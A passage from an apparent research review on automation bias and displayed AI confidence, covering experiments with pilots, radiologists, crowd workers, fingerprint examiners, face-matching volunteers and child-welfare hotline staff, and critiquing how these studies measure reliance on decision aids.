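Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more often than the right one after a wrong suggestion. All three groups also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so none of the groups was following the system blindly.

The figures compare different mammograms, and no group read the same images unaided, so some of the errors after a wrong suggestion might have happened anyway. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which also gave the radiologists a reason to trust a system that was then wrong 30% of the time.

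### When is following the aid a mistake?

Anyone who uses an aid that is usually right will sometimes make an error by following it, and that alone does not make them biased. In the 1999 cockpit experiment, a student who ignored the gauges and followed every message from the aid would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students with the aid averaged about 89, and students without it averaged about 84.

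Under the checking rule, skipping a check is a mistake only if the check was worth the effort. A wrong button press has little consequence for students in a laboratory, so even a glance at the gauges might not have seemed worthwhile to them. This possibility is hard to rule out in any experiment where participants earn course credit regardless of how they perform.

Still, two details of the 1999 results suggest that skipping checks was not a sensible trade-off for the students. They estimated that nearly one in five of the aid's instructions was wrong, an overestimate that should have made checking seem more worthwhile than it was. Skipping checks also doesn't seem to have helped them. If it had saved attention for the joystick, their tracking should have benefited, but it was not significantly better than that of students without an aid, and they found the task just as hard.

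Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can suggest the wrong cause and therefore the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every reason why people make errors with computer support. For instance, an alert in one corner of a screen might draw someone's eyes away from a problem in another corner. That person would miss the problem without having trusted the software too much, so training them to trust it less would not help.

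High error rates with very reliable aids are also ambiguous evidence of poor judgment. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Sensible operators would produce the same result, because a more reliable aid needs less checking.

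Some designs better distinguish bias from justified reliance. Giving another group the same cases without the aid, as in the 1999 experiment, shows which errors the aid caused. Recording which information people open, or where they look, shows whether they had information that could reveal an error and whether they looked at it. Recording people's answers before the advice appears shows when they abandon a correct judgement. Even then, researchers need to know how reliable participants believed the aid was and what consequences they would face for an error.

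### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn recorded participants' initial answers before giving them any advice. The study covered about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

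People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from AI, how often they switched depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate their understanding of it.

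The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks because it counts switches to both right and wrong answers. Many participants also had good reason to want help. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than a coin toss. Those who got none right later switched on more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The survey measured people's experience with AI as of 2022.

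Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they examined wrong advice separately, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

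Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that because the cadets had also chosen a military career, knew more about AI, and took the survey three years later. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, but the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship, so this result doesn't refute the earlier curve.

The paper's simpler comparison gives lower figures, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians. These appear to be shares of all the easier AI rounds, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion and treat as a bigger problem than automation bias. But the same way of counting seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already correct. The true rate of aversion could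 be much lower.

Even 18% is far below the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed in the 1999 cockpit experiment. People in the aircraft task had to study the picture and commit to an answer before any advice appeared, and they had no joystick to distract them. Parasuraman and Manzey's account would predict fewer errors under those conditions. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that these conditions explain the gap, and the aircraft task could not detect omission errors. In practice, many systems display their output before the operator has formed a view.

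In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and still describe automation bias as a critical challenge. Kahn and colleagues cite the review for the conclusion that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently.

### Verdicts without confidence

In the aircraft experiments, what the researchers call "confidence" was a description of the adviser, and participants never saw a probability. They read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained. In the nine-country survey, the more favourable description raised switching to the AI's answer by under two percentage points. The West Point cadets reacted more strongly, switching in 8.5% of rounds when they read about extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that testing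 was still under way, counting advice from both AI and humans. The matched civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good judgement, and it was reasonable given what the cadets knew. But the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so a reassuring sentence increased the cadets' reliance on the adviser described as well tested even though it was no more likely to be right.

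Most of the other aids displayed only a verdict. The students in the cockpit saw an instruction, and the pilots saw a fire message. The radiologists saw a BI-RADS category, which grades how suspicious an image looks, not how sure the system is of that grade. Only the written scenarios gave percentages, which described how reliable the computer and the gauges were in general. High rates of commission errors in these experiments are therefore not evidence that confidence scores make people careless.

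They are also not evidence that scores would help. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports that Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output as one way to reduce automation bias. The mammography experiment did not test this, but McGuirl and Sarter had already tried showing pilots a system's confidence.

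## Experiments that change the displayed confidence

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a computer aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft in flight. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence, continually updated on screen. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a "confidence trend display" that showed the current level and how it had changed over time.

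Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also judged the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. Reversing a response is some evidence of scrutiny, since the pilot has to notice that the aircraft is not recovering. But a pilot might also reverse it because the confidence on the screen had dropped, without checking anything else more closely.

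Both groups knew something about the aid's reliability, so the benefit came from seeing how its confidence varied from case to case. This fits the earlier calculation in which a calibrated score helped operators choose which flags to check.

### Better reliance, same accuracy

Later experiments mostly used AI and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts from 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and marital status. After answering, they could keep their answer or take the model's. Half also saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people, where N came from a well-calibrated confidence score. A correct final answer earned 5 cents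 and a wrong one cost 2 cents, and participants learned the outcome every time.

When participants saw the model's confidence score, they took its answer much more often if confidence was above 80%. Without the score, they took the answer about equally often whether confidence was high or low. The score affected participants in the same way when they couldn't see the model's answer and had to choose whether to let the model decide.

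Participants' final answers were no more accurate, however. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the same cases were difficult for both people and the model. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate even where its confidence was lowest. On a yes/no question, one of the two must be right when they disagree, so the model was right in most disagreements at every level of confidence. Someone who always took the model's answer would have been right 75% of the time, and no rule based only on the confidence score could have done better.

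In terms of the checking rule, a low score correctly signalled a high chance of error, but participants using their own judgement caught too few of those errors to help. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by hiding marital status from it and telling them they had done so. This made no significant difference to how often those participants took the model's answer. The advantage was small, though, because the model's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%.

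Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, varied both the AI's quality and whether participants saw its confidence. They asked 135 crowd workers to sort 192 distorted photos into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. Each participant worked with one of three AIs. Participants chose a category, saw the AI's advice, chose again and then learned the right answer. The confidence display coloured the 16 categories in shades of green, darker for higher confidence. Without it, only the AI's top choice was green.

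| AI's accuracy | Effect of the display on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing one's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About the same | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These are changes in odds, and the corresponding changes in accuracy are smaller. If 80% of final answers were right without the display, 23% lower odds would mean about 75% were right with it, and 14% higher odds would mean 82%. Still, displaying confidence made people change their answers more often with the AI whose advice least justified doing so.

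Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that miscalibration was responsible, because the least accurate AI also had the least accurate confidence scores. They could not separate the effect of miscalibration from that of low accuracy. The display also showed the AI's second and third choices, so some of the extra changes could have come from seeing new possible answers for a blurry photo rather than from seeing confidence.

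### When the score is too high or too low

The city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues isolates the effect of miscalibration, because the AI was right 70% of the time for every participant. Each of 126 online participants decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer with a percentage and a coloured confidence bar, and then gave a final answer. They did 10 practice photos and 30 main ones without ever learning whether they were right. The researchers left out feedback on the main photos because people who use AI at work often don't get it immediately.

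| | AI averages 60% confidence (too low) | 70% (calibrated) | 80% (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's answer | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Did not switch to the AI's answer when it was right | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy over first answers | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Ten points of overconfidence therefore cost participants about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. The inflated score led to more switches to wrong answers but no more switches to right ones. The score that was too low had the opposite problem: people missed more of the AI's right answers without avoiding its wrong ones. (The 73% and 83% seem to include photos where the participant already had the right answer, so the differences between groups are more informative than the levels.)

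Most participants thought the AI's confidence was about right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new participants. This time they told participants at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on the practice photos. About three quarters of the participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration. With the overconfident AI, switches to wrong answers fell from 41% to 32%. But people also became less willing to accept its right answers, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points without the warning. Participants reported less trust in the AI's predictions, although the predictions were as good as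 before.

The warning may have caused part of the problem. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. This 20-point gap is twice the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from an average confidence score of 80% would conclude that the AI was right 60% of the time. People get 65% of these photos right on their own, so ignoring the AI would seem sensible.

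This can't be the whole explanation, because the warning about underconfidence exaggerated the gap just as much in the other direction and did not make people adopt significantly more of the AI's answers. Even so, a warning that says "when this system shows 80%, it is right 70% of the time" would be more useful than "this system is overconfident", because it would tell the operator how much to adjust.

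### Do labels have the same effect?

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) displayed confidence as verbal labels instead of percentages. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The AI was right on half the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

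The researchers counted a label as calibrated if the AI was highly confident and right, or slightly confident and wrong. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had misleading ones, and on the remaining five the AI was moderately confident.

| | Label matched the outcome | Label was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Share of cases with appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
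| Automation bias: giving up a right answer for wrong advice, relative to keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias: keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, relative to accepting the advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

In the last two rows, a value above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the correct response. When the AI was right but displayed low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer kept it. Most people who had started with the right answer kept it even when the AI was wrong and displayed high confidence, but many more gave it up than when the AI was wrong and displayed low confidence.

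The experiment shows that people follow a label, but it doesn't compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. Everyone used the same AI, and the two columns contain different answers from it. Even a well-calibrated system will sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence. A person who accepted every "highly confident" answer and ignored every "slightly confident" one would do well in the first column and badly in the second, without noticing anything about calibration.

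Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness did not match, since they rated the advice as slightly more useful when the two matched (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). For most of the results, a simpler explanation seems to be that participants followed the label. The two columns also contain different puzzles, always in the same order, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the puzzles were.

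Fregosi and colleagues note that Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that making an AI look more confident than it should be sometimes improved people's accuracy. Inflated scores could help if people otherwise give good advice too little weight. But inflating scores is risky in a system that people use repeatedly, because they will eventually see it make confident mistakes.

### After a run of confident errors

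Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested what happens when a useful confidence score fails for a while. Across several versions of the experiment, 297 people played a betting game with 60 questions. For each question, the screen showed an AI's answer and a confidence percentage. The questions were about invented facts, so players could not know the answers or look them up. They judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the outcome.

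For one group, the AI gave five wrong answers in a row, starting at question 11, while displaying confidence between 70% and 100%. The scores then returned to normal for the last 45 questions. By the last 20 questions, players in this group had largely recovered the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, judging the AI correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for players who had never seen these errors. But they were still reluctant to act on their judgments, betting 5.3 cents on average compared with 6.8 cents.

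This reluctance cost players money. From question 19 onwards, players who had seen no confident errors earned 207 cents, compared with 158 cents for those who had seen five and 118 cents for those who had seen nine. A single confident error had no significant effect on bets. Five correct answers with very low confidence did less damage than five confident errors.

When the AI made confident errors on only one type of question, maths or trivia, players reduced their bets on both types, though more on the type where it had failed. An operator who notices a system making confident mistakes on one kind of case may therefore rely on it less for other kinds that it handles well.

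These players may have been reasonable. They did not know that the bad run was over, and a system that had just been wrong five times with high confidence could easily be wrong that way again. The failure was also unusually abrupt. In normal stretches of the game, right answers had scores between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so an answer scored above 55% was always right. With an ordinary calibrated system, players would have seen some high-scoring answers fail from the beginning, and five more might have surprised them less.

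### Learning to correct a score

If a score is wrong in a consistent way, people might learn to correct for it. For example, a benefits officer could find that flags scored 0.9 are right 70% of the time and start reading 0.9 as 0.7. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people online.

Participants watched a one-second animation of moving coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence percentage rounded to the nearest 10. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately and earned one cent if their judgement was correct. There were actually equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the only way to do well over 50 rounds was to learn what the confidence scores meant.

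Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI's confidence score. The AI was right half the time, so accepting or rejecting every answer would give 50% accuracy. All four versions separated right answers from wrong ones well enough that the best rule for accepting or rejecting answers would give 97% accuracy, but that rule differed between versions.

| Version | Typical score when the AI was right | Typical score when it was wrong | Best rule | People's accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
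|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected well for scores that were consistently too high or too low. By the end, the groups shown overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as the group shown standard scores. The share of wrong answers accepted by the group shown overconfident scores fell from 62% to 19%, though someone using the best rule would have accepted only about 3%.

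The reversed score was much harder to use. Participants began by trusting high scores, which made them less accurate than a coin toss. Many worked out that high confidence was a bad sign, but 44% were still below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the score on the screen, *c*, into their own estimate, *v*, of the chance that the AI is right:

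log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. After each round, the model compares *v* with the outcome and adjusts both numbers to reduce the error. A mistake the AI makes with high confidence lowers both *b* and *w*, while one it makes with low confidence lowers *b* but raises *w*, because the low score was a useful warning.

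At the start, *b* was about 0.60 and *w* about 0.69, so people treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8. By the formula, people now treated a score of 50% as about a 13% chance, but still treated a score of 80% as about an 88% chance.

People had learned which scores to distrust, instead of trusting the AI less overall. This is a better result than Li and colleagues got by warning participants about overconfidence, which also made them more reluctant to accept right answers. People seem to learn which scores to distrust from seeing many outcomes at different scores, but not from a general warning and ten practice photos.

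With the reversed score, the people who learned ended up with a *w* of −2.15, so they read the score backwards. Those who didn't learn had a *w* of almost exactly zero, so they had stopped using the score, although it still contained all the information they needed. According to the model, they had adjusted *w* about 30 times more slowly than the learners when the AI was wrong.

Testing would probably catch a product whose scores were reversed for every case, but scores could still be reversed for one type of case. If forged payslips look tidier than genuine ones, for example, software that checks documents might give its highest confidence scores to the forgeries. An operator would have to learn to trust high scores for most documents but distrust them for payslips, which may be harder than anything these participants had to learn.

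### Would operators get the feedback they need?

Conditions for learning were close to ideal in the dots experiment. Participants saw the outcome immediately after every decision, even when they rejected the AI's answer. They saw the AI make about 25 errors in a session that typically lasted nine minutes. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder.

In the earlier benefits agency example, flags scored 0.97 are right only 85% of the time. At that rate, an officer would have to follow about 170 of these flags to see 25 errors, even if the officer learned the outcome of every one. If the score were accurate, it would take more than 800.

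In practice, officers never learn many of the outcomes, and those they do learn can be misleading. Suppose an officer accepts 1,000 of these flags and wrongly stops 150 payments, but only one in ten of those claimants appeals successfully. The officer hears about 15 mistakes, so the flags look 98.5% right and an overconfident score seems slightly too cautious. An officer who rejects a correct flag may also never find out, because the fraud continues.

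Operators can also learn by checking cases themselves, but those who trust the score have little reason to. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, participants could compare the AI's answers with their own, but about three quarters did not notice that it was overconfident.

People can also keep correcting for a bias after it has gone. In the dots experiment the AI's bias never changed, so learning from its mistakes was always worthwhile. In the betting game the bias lasted for five questions, and players who had learned to correct for it lost money afterwards. Operators face both situations. A software update might fix an overconfident score, and an experienced officer who has learned to discount it would then reject good flags. Organisations could help by investigating a random sample of accepted and rejected flags and regularly telling operators how often flags with each score were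 right.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people very different information to work with.

| Experiment | On the screen | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy alone | Feedback after each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Times correct out of 10 | 75% | 65% | Yes |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | Shades of green | Three levels | Below, near or above the AI's | Yes |
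| Li and colleagues | Percentage and coloured bar | 70% | 65% | Only in practice, in the second experiment |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Verbal label | 50% | About 26% | None reported |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Percentage | 70% in normal stretches | No way to know the answer | Yes |
| Li and Steyvers | Percentage | 50% | No way to know the answer | Yes |

A good confidence score helps people recognize when to doubt the AI, but it improves the final decision only if their own judgment is better in those cases. That depends largely on whether they know something the system does not. In the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people and the model had nearly the same facts, and the score did not improve decisions. A calibrated score could be more useful to an officer who can phone an employer and get information that the software lacks.

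People's decisions can become more accurate without their judgement improving. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Showing the AI's accuracy made people accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Their decisions improved, but only because almost any increase in reliance on an AI so much more accurate than they were would have improved them. If the AI were less accurate than its users, the same display would make their decisions worse.

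Other information on the screen can also weaken the score's influence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and that the quality of its explanations substantially changed the effect of confidence. The scores may have mattered more in the other experiments because participants had little else to judge the AI by.

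The stakes were small in all of these experiments, though the pilots may have seen theirs as higher. Participants who misjudged the dots missed out on one cent. The checking rule predicts that people will check more when errors have worse consequences, but none of these experiments varied the consequences, so they can't test that prediction. Li and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious in medicine or the military. But professionals also have less time per case than a crowd worker with a single task, which could make them less cautious.

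In *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for using artificial tasks, yes/no decisions and participants without relevant work experience. They propose an experiment in which employed adults choose from eight replies to customer emails. This would be more realistic, although someone new to a product still won't have the knowledge of an experienced support worker.

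### Switching is not checking

All these experiments show that people respond to displayed confidence, but most provide little evidence on whether it changes how closely they check. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists mainly accuracy, agreement with the AI and switching to its answer. These measures don't distinguish an operator who switches after studying the evidence carefully from one who switches after glancing at the score.

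In the experiments on incomes, distorted photos, cities and puzzles, as in the aircraft identification task, participants had to answer before they saw any advice. A high score therefore could not lead them to skip studying the case, and could only affect how much weight they gave to their own answer. Zhang and colleagues also made participants wait ten seconds before they could submit a prediction. Scores could affect checking much more in systems that show them first.

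The betting game and the dots experiment showed people the score before they made any judgement, but gave them no evidence to check. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that players made decisions faster as the betting game went on. Since players had only the score to go on, they may just have got used to the task.

In the remaining study, the aircraft's behaviour could show pilots that a response was failing, and those who saw updated confidence reacted to such signs more often. This is still indirect evidence, because it doesn't show which instruments they looked at. A better test would show operators the score first, let them take extra time to open further evidence containing hidden errors, and record what they open and which errors they find.

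A high score may also make people surer of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. The effect is small, but it is relevant to accountability because when an operator later says they were sure of a decision, that confidence may have come partly from the system.

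## Scores and ranked lists in professional work

Most participants in the experiments on displayed confidence were crowd workers with a few cents at stake. Fingerprint examiners, child-welfare screeners and judges make decisions that can put someone in jail or send an investigator to a family's home, and they usually know their work well. But few of them see a probability. Examiners work from a ranked list with similarity scores, while screeners and judges get a risk grade, sometimes with a recommendation.

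### Fingerprints at the top of the list

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, they can use an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) to search a database for similar prints. The software returns a ranked list of candidates, and an examiner compares each one with the crime-scene print. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether a print's place in the list affects the examiner. Dror and Wertheim sent altered lists to 23 working examiners as part of their normal casework, without telling them about the study. Few studies control what examiners see on the screen while the examiners believe the cases are real.

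Each examiner received 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, with 10 or 20 candidates for each, and had to reach a conclusion about every candidate. About half the lists contained the matching print. The researchers placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, and varied its position from one examiner to another.

Examiners often missed the match, either excluding it or calling the comparison inconclusive. They missed it 26% of the time when it was first on the list, 28% when it was near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% when it was last. These differences were not statistically significant.

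Examiners spent significantly more time on a matching print when it was first in the list than when the same print was lower down. In quick comparisons, they were also more likely to miss a match lower in the list than one at the top. Position mattered much less in longer comparisons. But the examiners chose how long to look, so this pattern doesn't prove that haste caused the errors.

Examiners declared a match with the wrong person 49 times in 55,200 comparisons, mostly with the first or second candidate. In 37 of those cases the examiner had declared more than one match in the same list, which the researchers thought might be a slip with the mouse. The other 12 errors also clustered near the top. Similarity could explain this clustering, because the non-matching candidates seem to have stayed in the software's order, with those most like the crime-scene print near the top. Dror and Wertheim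 attribute the clustering to rank and rule out similarity because some of the errors occurred when the true match was further down the same list. But those errors don't rule out similarity, because a close lookalike can fool an examiner whether or not the true match is also in the list.

They ran two more experiments of similar size. In the second, they shuffled some of the lists, and the 31 false matches again clustered near the top. This is better evidence for an effect of rank, although they analyzed the shuffled and unshuffled lists together. Examiners also missed more true matches in the shuffled lists.

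The second and third experiments also stretched the range of the similarity scores, so that high scores looked higher and low scores lower. This had no significant overall effect on missed matches. In the third experiment, examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores, but position no longer had a significant effect on time. Rank and score both seem to influence where examiners direct their effort, but the evidence that either changes their conclusions is fairly weak.

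Spending more time on the first candidate is sensible in ordinary casework. Most successful AFIS searches have the match at the top of the list, so under the checking rule, time spent there is more useful than time spent on the twentieth candidate. The experiment put matches at the bottom as often as at the top, which made this habit look worse than it is in ordinary casework.

The top candidate can also be the one most likely to lead to a false identification. A search of tens of millions of prints is far more likely to turn up a near-identical print from the wrong person than a search of the experiment's roughly 3,000 sets. Dror and Wertheim point to the FBI's investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, in which examiners wrongly identified an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. His print was remarkably similar to the one under investigation, and examiners would probably never have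 compared the two without such a large search. An examiner who treats a high rank as extra evidence of a match is therefore counting the similarity twice, first in the software's ranking and then in their own comparison.

### When the verdict comes first

Some face recognition software gives only a verdict, with no rank or score. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how such a verdict affects the person who reviews it. Their 376 paid volunteers, who were not professional examiners, rated printed pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person). Some volunteers saw the faces alone. Others also saw a label, "same person" on green or "different people" on orange, and read that it came from a computer or from a human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the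 other half.

The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers said they trusted computers more than humans to identify people, but a human's label influenced them just as much as a computer's.

The researchers also asked whether the labels had made people look less carefully. They used signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple error rate combines: sensitivity, or how well a person's ratings distinguish matching pairs from non-matching ones, and the criterion, or how much similarity a person requires before answering "same". An earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, which would reduce sensitivity. Howard and colleagues found no reduction in sensitivity, but a label changed how much similarity volunteers required.

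This affects d, the share of errors that a check catches. Suppose a reviewer's ratings average 1 for matching pairs and −1 for non-matching ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the reviewer answers "same" whenever the rating is above zero. Working alone, the reviewer errs 25% of the time. Now suppose a "same person" label lowers the cutoff by 0.5 and a "different people" label raises it by the same amount. The reviewer then errs 16% of the time when the label is right and 37% of the time when it is wrong. The reviewer examines the faces just as carefully with the labels as without them, but catches fewer of the software's mistakes.

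If the software in this example is right 95% of the time, the reviewer's overall error rate is about 17%, which is better than the reviewer alone but much worse than the software's 5%. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people did better with help from a simulated face recognition system but consistently did worse than the system alone. Participants overruled many of its correct decisions and often left its mistakes uncorrected, even when those mistakes were only on pairs that people normally find easy.

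Attention may still be important despite both results. Howard's volunteers had no time limit and nothing else to do, unlike the students in the cockpit experiments, who also had to use a joystick. The labels could have reduced attention more in a busy workplace.

### Random scores on innocent faces

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested numerical scores by asking 149 American adults to act as facial examiners in an armed robbery case. Participants compared a surveillance image of the robber with three candidates that face recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. All three men were presumably innocent lookalikes whose photos the researchers had found online.

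| Score shown | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The score changed how similar the faces looked to participants but not which man they identified. Three quarters of participants identified someone, and all of them were wrong.

The experiment can't show that scores are harmless when people make the final decision, because it had no comparison group that saw the same faces without scores. All three scores were also high. Someone who read them as percentages might have thought that the software rated each man a likely match, and a score of 30 might have had a different effect. The man with a score of 98 always came first, so the order could explain some of the difference in similarity ratings. Participants also paid poor attention. Only 14% made fewer than two mistakes when asked which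 of six statements about the candidates were true.

In another task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. Participants who identified someone chose the man with previous convictions for similar crimes 51% of the time, compared with 26% for a man who had been in prison at the time and 23% for a man who had served in the Coast Guard. Biographical details may therefore influence people more than scores do. However, this task used faces of Black men, while the scored task used faces of White men, and most participants were White. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, which could have made participants more susceptible to bias.

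Stewart and Kukucka cite the fingerprint research as showing that examiners more often declared a match with the print at the top of the list, whether or not it really matched. This claim goes further than Dror and Wertheim's results, in which examiners recognised the true match about equally often at the top and the bottom.

Using lay participants may be less of a limitation here than in the fingerprint research. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government audit which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in comparing faces. But real investigators also have other evidence, and they know that their decisions may lead to an arrest.

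### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference to the display, since nothing else varies. Assigning random scores to reports of child abuse would be unethical, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that had a similar effect.

The county's hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" each report, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. It uses public records to estimate the chance that a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report, then sorts each estimate into one of twenty equal groups ranked by risk. A score of 20 means that the child is in the riskiest twentieth, but it doesn't correspond to a particular probability. If the placement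 score is 18 or more for any child in the report, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

For some time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of families' histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those on which staff had no discretion. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

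Staff did use the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases whose correct score warranted the mandatory label before it was introduced, and 71% afterwards. The tool changed which families the county investigated, while the total share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%.

But staff did not rely on the score alone. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, but 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They investigated almost 60% of cases whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. Staff were about equally likely to investigate high-risk cases that should have been labelled mandatory whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

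The investigations suggest that staff were right about the cases that had been scored too low. When staff sent an investigator to one of these cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for other investigated cases in that range.

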